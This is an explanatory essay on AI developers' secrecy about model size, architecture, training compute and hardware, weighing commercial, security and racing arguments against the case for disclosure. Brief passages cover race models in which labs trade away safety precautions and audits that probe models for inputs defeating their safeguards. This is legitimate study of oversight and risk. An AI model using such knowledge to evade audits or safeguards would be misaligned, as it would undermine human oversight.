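# Secrecy about the size, architecture and hardware of advanced AI systems, and the case for and against it

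## What the technical specifications are and how they stopped being published

The technical specifications of an AI model are its number of parameters, how they are arranged, and the amount of computation and the hardware used to train it. Until about 2022, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually published these facts in the paper announcing a model. As of 2026, the leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) publish almost none of them for their strongest models, citing competition and safety. Critics reply that this leaves researchers, customers and governments to judge powerful systems without knowing basic facts about them.

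How a developer releases a model also affects what outsiders can see. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but a closed model runs only through the developer's own service, where users see its answers and a price.

### Parameters and architecture

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It handles text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve the model's predictions on a huge body of text. A model's size is its parameter count. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

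The architecture is the plan for how those numbers fit together. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, where a token draws information from the tokens before it, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is the number of values that represent each token inside it. Those two figures nearly determine the model's size. In this design, the attention part of a layer holds about 4 × width² parameters and the feedforward part about 8 × width², so the 96 layers hold roughly 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion. A developer that wants to hide the size therefore has to hide a good part of the architecture too.

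GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which the feedforward part of a layer has many parallel versions, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

DeepSeek (2024), the Chinese company behind the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, described in its technical report how the model chooses experts for each token. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers. Each expert has its own list, learned in training, and the layer combines the two lists into a score between 0 and 1 for how well the token and expert match. It runs the token through only the 8 best-scoring experts out of 256 and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Without intervention, such a system tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so during training DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score,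 lowering it when the expert receives too many tokens and raising it when it receives too few.

Such a model has two parameter counts, total and active. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active, meaning that they work on any given token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) points out that this is about one eighteenth of the total. The share is larger than 8 in 256 because the attention parts and some shared experts run for every token. The total count determines how much memory is needed to hold the model, and the active count determines most of the arithmetic per token, and so much of the cost of running it. A rumour that a closed model "has two trillion parameters" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it refers to.

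### Training compute and hardware

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI development, explains two ways to estimate training compute in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One counts the operations the model must perform, and the other works from the hardware used.

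For transformers the counting method comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass computes one set of quantities for the parameters and another for the intermediate results. Each set takes about as much computation as the prediction, so the backward pass adds about 4 operations.

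OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues used the same formula with the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion and got 3.14 × 10²³. They left out the attention operation, which they say usually adds less than 10% for models of this kind.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use the active parameter count rather than the total. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using its 37 billion active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while using all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives the total parameter count and the active share for two early Google models of this type. Both use only a small share of their parameters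 for each token, whereas GPT-3 uses all of them.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| GShard-600B (2020) | 619 billion | about 1.5 billion | 1.33 × 10²² |
| Switch Transformer (2020) | 1,500 billion | about 1.5 billion | 8.22 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

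The largest model in the table took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The comparison is imperfect because GShard-600B is a translation model and the developers trained on different amounts of text, but it still shows that total size alone is a poor guide to how much compute a developer used.

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

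The chips are mostly GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel, or custom equivalents such as Google's TPUs. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip running at full capacity. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and it falls well short of 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Chips also differ greatly between generations, so analysts often count a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.

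For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues listed 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips running for 14.8 days. Each V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and the measured speed was 24.6 trillion, or about 20% utilisation. Multiplying the number of chips by the measured speed and the running time gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, the same total again. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI supplied both the measured speed and the total operations, and the running time can be calculated from those two figures and the chip count.

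Outsiders rarely have the measured speed, so they have to assume one. Epoch AI's documentation for its model database, *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. Applying 30% to GPT-3's chips and days would give 4.8 × 10²³, about 50% more than the true figure. That error is tolerable for most purposes. Larger errors arise when the chip count or duration is a guess, or when outsiders don't know which number format the developer used, because a chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision.

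DeepSeek-V3 shows how full disclosure lets others check a developer's claims. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 2.788 million chip-hours for all of training, including 2.664 million for the main stage. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used the published architecture to estimate that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's total. This method of checking requires knowing the architecture.

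Even a complete set of figures normally covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.576 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and, as the company wrote, leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Outside estimates of the undisclosed part can be badly wrong. Patterson and colleagues describe an outside estimate of the energy Google had used in an automated search for a better transformer design. The estimators assumed that Google's researchers had run the search on full-size tasks, but the researchers had used small stand-ins. The energy figure was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and the emissions figure was 88 times too high for Google's own data centres.

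Epoch AI gives every model in its database an error band. It has 90% confidence that a "confident" entry is right to within a factor of 3 either way, a "likely" one within 10, and a "speculative" one within about 31. The compute figure for GPT-3 is public to three digits, but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

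### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The GPT-3 paper disclosed a lot by later standards. It listed eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the layers, width and attention heads for each. It also gave the mix of training data and the type of chip, identified the cluster as Microsoft's, and included the appendix on compute. Patterson and colleagues published the number of chips and the running time a year later. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were among the GPT-3 paper's authors.

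OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 along with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which runs to 98 pages, most of them about test results, limitations and risks. Only a few lines describe how OpenAI built the model. GPT-4 is a transformer that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then tuned using human feedback. OpenAI withheld all other details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report does not argue for either reason.

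One chart in that report shows how carefully OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute. To show that it could predict GPT-4's performance before training finished, the company fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models, none trained with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve had the form L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants. It predicted GPT-4's final error closely. The chart measures compute relative to GPT-4, which sits at 1, so readers can see the shape of the relationship but can't convert any point on it to FLOP.

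Publishing some specifications can also reveal others. The counting formula links size, tokens and compute, so anyone who knows two can calculate the third. They can also calculate compute from the hardware figures. That may be part of why OpenAI withheld so many items, though the company hasn't given that reason.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more forthcoming in an interview with James Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, which The Verge published the day after the launch. He disowned the company's earlier openness: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AI is going to become extremely powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

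That argument is about handing over the model itself. Disclosing the number of parameters reveals much less, and Sutskever acknowledged that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition for withholding it, although he expected that to change. He said the company kept the training data secret for much the same reason, because it regards data as technology. So the company seems to have kept GPT-4's parameter count secret at first mostly for commercial reasons. The stated safety case rested on what later, stronger models might do.

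The reaction was largely hostile. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023), in Fortune, collected the jokes about "ClosedAI". Much of the serious criticism, though, was about training data, a related subject with its own disputes over copyright and bias. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training set, and told The Verge that without knowing what was in it, people could not tell where the model would fail. The parameter count would have been little help in predicting those failures.

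OpenAI's leadership has since sounded less certain. In early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's open models shook the industry, chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He favoured the idea of publishing more research.

### Who would see a specification

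A developer can disclose technical details to some audiences and not others, though arguments about secrecy often treat disclosure as all or nothing. In its report, OpenAI said it would give further details to "additional third parties" who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The case for disclosure differs among at least three possible recipients.

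The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest against publishing specifications, because competitors and foreign governments can read them too, and a developer can't take a published number back. But only publication lets everyone check a developer's claims. Patterson and colleagues pointed to the history of computer benchmarking, where making companies release enough for others to reproduce their results had been an effective deterrent to fudging. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* adds that routine reporting would let researchers tell how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from better methods.

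Regulators need fewer technical details than the public might like to have, but more than the public now gets. Some laws impose duties only above a certain amount of training compute, and officials can't tell whether such a law applies to a system without knowing how much compute was used to train it. Developers can give regulators this figure in confidence, so the objection that disclosure helps competitors matters only if the agency might leak it. Confidential filing doesn't help outside researchers reproduce results, however.

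Contracted auditors are outside specialists whom a developer allows to examine its models under an agreement. To design their tests, they may need details that neither of the other audiences would use, such as the architecture. What they can pass on depends on the agreement, which the developer usually helps to write. Their independence is therefore open to doubt. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that such decisions shouldn't be left to individual companies and that independent third parties should have a larger role. OpenAI chose the outside advisers in its report itself, so they fell some way short of the independence she was asking for.

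### After GPT-4

The GPT-4 report at least had the form of a research paper. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documents for each generation of the family and finds that later models come with a mixture of product pages, release notes and system cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and tests). OpenAI has published less technical detail about its newer models, even as they reach more people.

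The system being described has also become harder to define. OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a system containing a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that sends each request to one or the other. Even someone inside the company would no longer have an obvious answer to how many parameters GPT-5 has, so a useful disclosure would have to give figures for each component.

OpenAI's competitors also began withholding specifications, and yearly audits now score them all on disclosure. The broadest survey is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Its chapter *Research and Development* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, 80 of them released without training code. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. Stanford HAI thinks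 this probably understates growth, because the developers of the biggest models have stopped reporting. Estimates of training compute, which analysts can make without the developers' help, kept rising over the same period.

Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter count, dataset size or training duration of several of the most resource-intensive models. Estimates suggest that American models still use more training compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI says it can't fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because the American developers haven't reported their figures.

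## The arguments for keeping specifications secret

Others have argued for secrecy more fully than OpenAI did in its GPT-4 report. The commercial argument is that publication gives competitors for free what cost billions to learn. The security argument is that it gives the same knowledge to hostile governments and careless developers. A third argument, from game theory, is that rivals take more risks with safety when they know how close they are to one another. All three arguments are much stronger for some specifications than for others, and they are weakest for the parameter count alone.

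### What trade-secret law protects

Training a leading model takes many experiments, and a lot of them fail. A competitor who learns which design worked can skip the failures and sell a similar product without having to recover their cost. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains the economic theory behind this worry. Ideas cost almost nothing to share, so in the short run society gains if everyone can use them. But a company that can't profit from its discoveries has less reason to pay for the next one. Requiring the whole industry to be open could therefore slow progress, and Bostrom expects the loss from a large slowdown to outweigh the gain from cheaper access.

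American law protects such discoveries as trade secrets. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers designs, formulas, processes and computer code, provided that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adds that facts an employee has only memorised can also qualify.

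Publishing a model's specifications permanently ends their trade-secret protection. A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish the invention in return for exclusive rights for a limited time. Trade-secret protection can last indefinitely, but it is weaker. The American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017) explains that a competitor may lawfully take a product apart to learn how it works, or arrive at the same idea independently. If a rival works out a model's size from its speed and price, trade-secret law generally gives the developer no remedy.

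The legal case for treating a parameter count as a trade secret is weak. The count may not qualify as secret if outsiders can estimate it well enough, and it has no value from being secret if competitors have no use for it. A developer needs no legal grounds to withhold the number, but trade secret status matters when somebody takes the information or a government demands it.

### What a rival could do with each specification

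Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, offer a way to judge how sensitive a piece of know-how is. They ask how complex it is, how many employees need it, where it resides, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Its worth to a thief depends on two further things: whether it carries over to other models and hardware, and how long it will stay ahead of what others discover for themselves. RAND doesn't rank specifications, but its questions suggest an order like this:

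| Specification | What a rival gains | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | A hint about scale and running cost | Nearly everything |
| Training compute, type and number of chips | A spending target | The chips |
| Architecture in outline | A direction to try, and fewer failed experiments | The details that make it work |
| Training recipe (data preparation, settings, later tuning) | Savings on every later model | Chips, data and skilled engineers |
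| Design of a custom chip | Possibly a better chip than it can buy | A manufacturer able to make it |

Secrecy about hardware covers two kinds of information that are often confused. A competitor who learns the type and number of chips used in a training run mostly learns which chips to buy and how many. A chip's design is itself a product, though few companies could use a stolen one because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

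Training recipes are valuable because developers can reuse them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that had obtained the method before its inventors published it could have improved every model it trained afterwards, though the method alone would not have given it a model to sell. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a one-year lead in methods is equivalent to having nearly three times as many chips.

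There is one good argument for keeping the parameter count secret, which is that it can help reveal a research finding. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. With the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text gave better results. DeepMind published the finding. If it hadn't, anyone who saw both the parameter count and the token count of its next model could have guessed the finding, though the parameter count alone would have been much harder to interpret.

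Against the commercial argument, Bostrom points out that companies still have many incentives to innovate when they are open about their work. Copying takes time, so the originator keeps a head start. Companies also profit from assets that complement an idea, which for an AI developer would include its data centres and customer base. And talented researchers like to publish, which gives employers a reason to let them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the means to carry it out. That limits the threat to a fairly small group of companies, which are also the ones most likely to find the same methods on their own.

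If the commercial argument is right, a rival that obtains a specification should improve faster than its own research can explain. We would also expect developers to guard each fact roughly in proportion to how useful it is to rivals, and to be willing to publish outdated figures. Newer models surpassed GPT-4 long ago, but OpenAI still keeps that model's training compute secret. A competitor would gain almost nothing from the number now, so the secrecy is probably partly due to habit or a reluctance to set a precedent.

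### Hostile states and reckless developers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the security argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within a few years, and he thought it would decide military competition between the United States and China. He wanted developers to protect both a model's weights, which are the values of its parameters, and the "algorithmic secrets" used to build it. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would have done China little good without those secrets. He considered the secrets more urgent to protect because laboratories were already working out the methods for AGI.

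Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. He expected American developers to be years ahead if nothing leaked, so their secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. At threefold a year, that range assumes a lead of about two to four years. For comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold.

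He also argued that secrecy improves safety, because a developer with a lead of a year or two can stop to fix problems, while one with a lead of a month or two has no time to. Bostrom had made the same point in more general terms. If a control method needs six months of work after the rest of a system is finished, or makes the system run a hundred times slower, a developer with a narrow lead that uses it may be overtaken by a less careful one. Sharing algorithms narrows leads, because developers then differ mainly in their computing power and data.

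Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, and openness about goals and plans is generally welcome. He worries mainly about openness on scientific methods and source code, especially late in the race, because anything published early would probably have spread by then anyway. He also sees a drawback to developers becoming secretive later. If a developer can withdraw its openness at any time, that openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

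Aschenbrenner's historical example comes close to an argument for keeping a single number secret. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would work in a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. With no published figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. But Fermi's figure would have settled a specific question the Germans were already investigating. A parameter count seldom settles anything so definite, though an announcement that a new architecture works at full scale might.

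*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more careful way to decide when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and two master's students had replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile. Attackers gain from a publication only if they can apply the knowledge and could not have found it alone, so those who gain most are in a middle range of ability, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if the publication helps them find a remedy that people can easily adopt.

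Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Publishing the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker against a nuclear attack. Shevlane and Dafoe place much AI research nearer the second case, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

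Shevlane and Dafoe's test distinguishes fairly sharply between specifications. A fraudster can do nothing with the number of parameters in a closed model. A leading Chinese laboratory could use a training recipe, but might well have discovered much of it already. The recipe would most help a government or company with plenty of chips but second-rate methods. Neither the recipe nor the parameter count helps defenders much, so on security grounds alone the recipe should stay secret and it hardly matters whether the parameter count is published. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account.

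More recent security writing is mostly about how hard it is to keep the valuable secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) criticises security at the model developers, and warns that a national AI project built from existing components could bring Chinese sabotage into its data centres. A published list of a cluster's equipment might help a saboteur choose a target, which is probably the best security reason for secrecy about hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways know-how can leak, including casual conversation. Their two highest levels of protection require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and might need government help.

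Such measures can slow research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that security able to withstand a hostile state would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. Aschenbrenner argues that research at 90% speed with the results kept is better than research at full speed with the results stolen. His argument is persuasive about national advantage but less so about safety, where a delay does harm even if nobody steals anything.

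Tight control of the same facts inside the company would be a sign that developers take this argument seriously. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any vetting. Refusing to publish a figure does little to stop a foreign intelligence service that can recruit an employee who knows it. Aschenbrenner also predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. It is hard to tell whether he was right, because a laboratory that catches up may have stolen a method or found its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the efficiency of DeepSeek's models at least partly to algorithmic innovation, and a successful rival with good methods of its own is evidence against a lead of several years.

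### Racing, and what rivals know about each other

The third argument would apply even if nobody could copy anything. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

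A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Each team's next move depends on what it knows.

In the first case, no team knows even its own capability, so all n teams choose the same s. If one of them lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and turning a loss into a win is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If this exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

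If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks.

If every team has full information, only the gap between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must set its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. The leader can therefore choose s = gap/e without being overtaken, because overtaking would then be so dangerous that the runner-up would rather lose.

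Take two bitter rivals with e = 1 and µ = 2, and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses s = 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the gap is 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, and the risk is 70%. But with a runner-up at only 0.3, public knowledge lets the leader choose total safety, while a leader who can't see the runner-up still runs the 25% risk. So information helps when rivals are far apart and hurts when they are close. Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

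| Enmity e | Ceiling µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI developers have a fair idea of their own abilities, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Of those two, secrecy lowers the risk by about 8 points in the first row and 4 in the second, but raises it by 11 in the third, where skill matters little and the rivals are less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes it harder for teams to agree to slow down.

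The main reply comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, the chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where k is a team's score and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows the model approaches the original one. In their main example, with high enmity and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition above m = 6 and private knowledge is the more dangerous below it. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little, and teams that can see each other quickly become more careful. A weak team that knows only its own weakness goes on gambling.

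The value of secrecy depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high when a technology refines an existing one. Scaling up language models looks more like refinement, since OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. So by Emery-Xu and colleagues' own criterion, their reply is weaker for today's leading developers than for a field still looking for its basic method.

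Emery-Xu and colleagues show how secrecy can make a rival look stronger than it is. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production while hiding the real numbers. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Other cases favour secrecy. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, whereas the public launch of Sputnik started one. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these episodes to illustrate their model, so the episodes show that each effect can happen but give little evidence of how often.

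Protecting the leader's advantage does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that between bitter enemies the shared risk can fall when the laggard catches up. *The IAEA Solution* finds that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries, which complete secrecy would rule out. However, in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. That is a reason to keep a laggard from learning its position, unless it would then imagine a worse one.

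All of these models concern how capable a rival is, and specifications are only an indirect guide to that. Developers announce benchmark scores when they release a system, so rivals already know roughly how capable it is. They don't know what a laboratory has built but not yet released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents this directly by letting rivals observe capabilities only after a delay. Rivals would learn something new about the race from the training compute of an unreleased system, but very little from the parameter count of one already on sale.

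If the racing argument is right, developers should become more cautious when they can't see their rivals' progress and less cautious after a close competitor reveals its own. Leading developers have hidden most specifications since 2023, and estimates of their training compute have kept rising. That doesn't refute the argument, because the race might have been even faster without secrecy, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself tends to produce secrecy. But a developer that withheld information to calm a race would hide its test results first, whereas developers advertise those results and hide parameter counts.

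## The arguments for publishing specifications

Anyone with an account can test what a closed model can do. The case for publishing specifications rests on helping outsiders judge other things, such as how much electricity the model uses, whether its developer succeeded through better methods or more chips, and whether other researchers would get the same result. These judgements depend on different facts, and the parameter count alone is not enough for any of them.

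| What an outsider wants to judge | What the outsider needs | Use of the parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Access to the model | None |
| How efficiently the developer used its computing power | Training compute and test scores | Helps to calculate compute |
| How fast AI will advance | Training compute for many models over several years | Helps to calculate compute |
| Whether a law with a compute threshold applies | Training compute | Helps to calculate compute |
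| Energy used in training | Type and number of chips, hours, and the power other equipment draws | None if the hardware is public |
| Emissions from training | Energy used, location and source of electricity | None if the energy is public |
| Energy per answer | Metered electricity and the number and length of answers | A rough guide, if it is the active count |
| Whether others can reproduce a result | Nearly everything, including data and code | Necessary but far from enough |
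| Whether the model is safe | Access to its inner workings and training records | Little |

### Efficiency, reproduction and safety

Training compute has the clearest scientific use, since researchers need it to separate better methods from greater scale. Estimates are a poor substitute for published figures. Stanford HAI explains that when a developer has revealed too little for Epoch AI's two usual methods, analysts can estimate compute from the model's benchmark scores, using models of known compute as a guide. These estimates may be good enough for a long-run trend, but using them to compare efficiency is circular. A developer that reached a high score with unusually little compute would appear in the database as having used a lot. Forecasts that extend the trend contain some of this error, because part of the data assumes that the old link between compute and ability still holds.

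Afridi and colleagues argue that when a new generation of OpenAI's GPT series does better than the last, outside researchers can't tell whether the cause was a better design, a bigger training budget, cleaner data, more work after the main training run, or the software tools attached to the model. They conclude that incomplete disclosure weakens reproduction, auditing and comparisons between generations.

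They also note that OpenAI decides which version of a model a given name refers to, where its router sends each request, and when to withdraw an old version. A researcher who repeats an experiment some months later may be testing a different system without knowing it, and publishing specifications would not remove this obstacle.

Full reproduction would require the most disclosure. It needs the training recipe, which developers have the best commercial and security reasons to protect, and enough chips to run the recipe again. Reproducibility is therefore a good reason to want some fully open developers, but a weak reason to make every developer publish a parameter count. Developers could meet much of Afridi and colleagues' complaint with a smaller disclosure, giving the training compute for each generation and a dated notice whenever the system behind a name changes.

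*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats "black-box" access, in which a safety auditor sends the model questions and sees only its answers, as the minimum for an informative audit. This kind of access requires no specifications and works with any architecture. It also tests the system as customers will use it and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets than stronger forms of access.

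Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should be able to do more than query a model and see its outputs. With "white-box" access to a model's parameters and internal calculations, auditors can search more effectively for inputs that defeat its safeguards, study how it reaches an answer, and retrain it slightly to see whether harmful abilities return. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see records such as training methods, data and the results of the developer's own tests.

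Technical specifications would be a minor part of those records. Knowing that a model has a trillion parameters doesn't help an auditor find a hidden flaw, but access to the parameters themselves might. A developer can also share all of this with auditors in confidence, so the argument supports auditor access more than publication.

### What Google and Mistral published about energy

Energy use is a good test case for publishing specifications, because developers can measure it, the public has an interest in it, and outsiders have been publishing estimates of it for years.

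Those estimates vary widely. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that one ChatGPT prompt used about 3 watt-hours (Wh), assuming a model of 175 billion parameters on chips that are now old. In 2025 Epoch AI assumed about 100 billion active parameters on newer chips and estimated 0.3 Wh. Sam Altman then said the average prompt used 0.34 Wh, without explaining how OpenAI had calculated the figure.

Google went further in August 2025. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh, less than a television uses in nine seconds. Google metered the machines that serve Gemini and divided the electricity by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06, idle machines kept in reserve 0.02, and cooling and other overheads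 another 0.02. Counting only busy chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh, so Google did not choose the lowest figure it could have.

The figure still excludes training, the networks outside Google's data centres, and users' own devices. The analysis covers only text prompts, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) pointed out, so it gives no figure for making images or video. Mytton noted in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google never precisely defines a prompt.

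The median Google published is the average energy per prompt of a single unnamed model. Google calculates this average for each of its models, ranks the models by it, and reports the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. That is reasonable for describing a typical user, but calculating Gemini's total consumption requires the average across all prompts and the number of prompts, and Google published neither.

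Google reported emissions of 0.03 grams of CO₂ equivalent (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide) per prompt. For electricity, it used a "market-based" rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which credits Google for the clean power it buys. The "location-based" rate, which reflects the grids that supply its data centres, was 345 grams. At that rate, a prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times as much. Elsworth and colleagues published both rates, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

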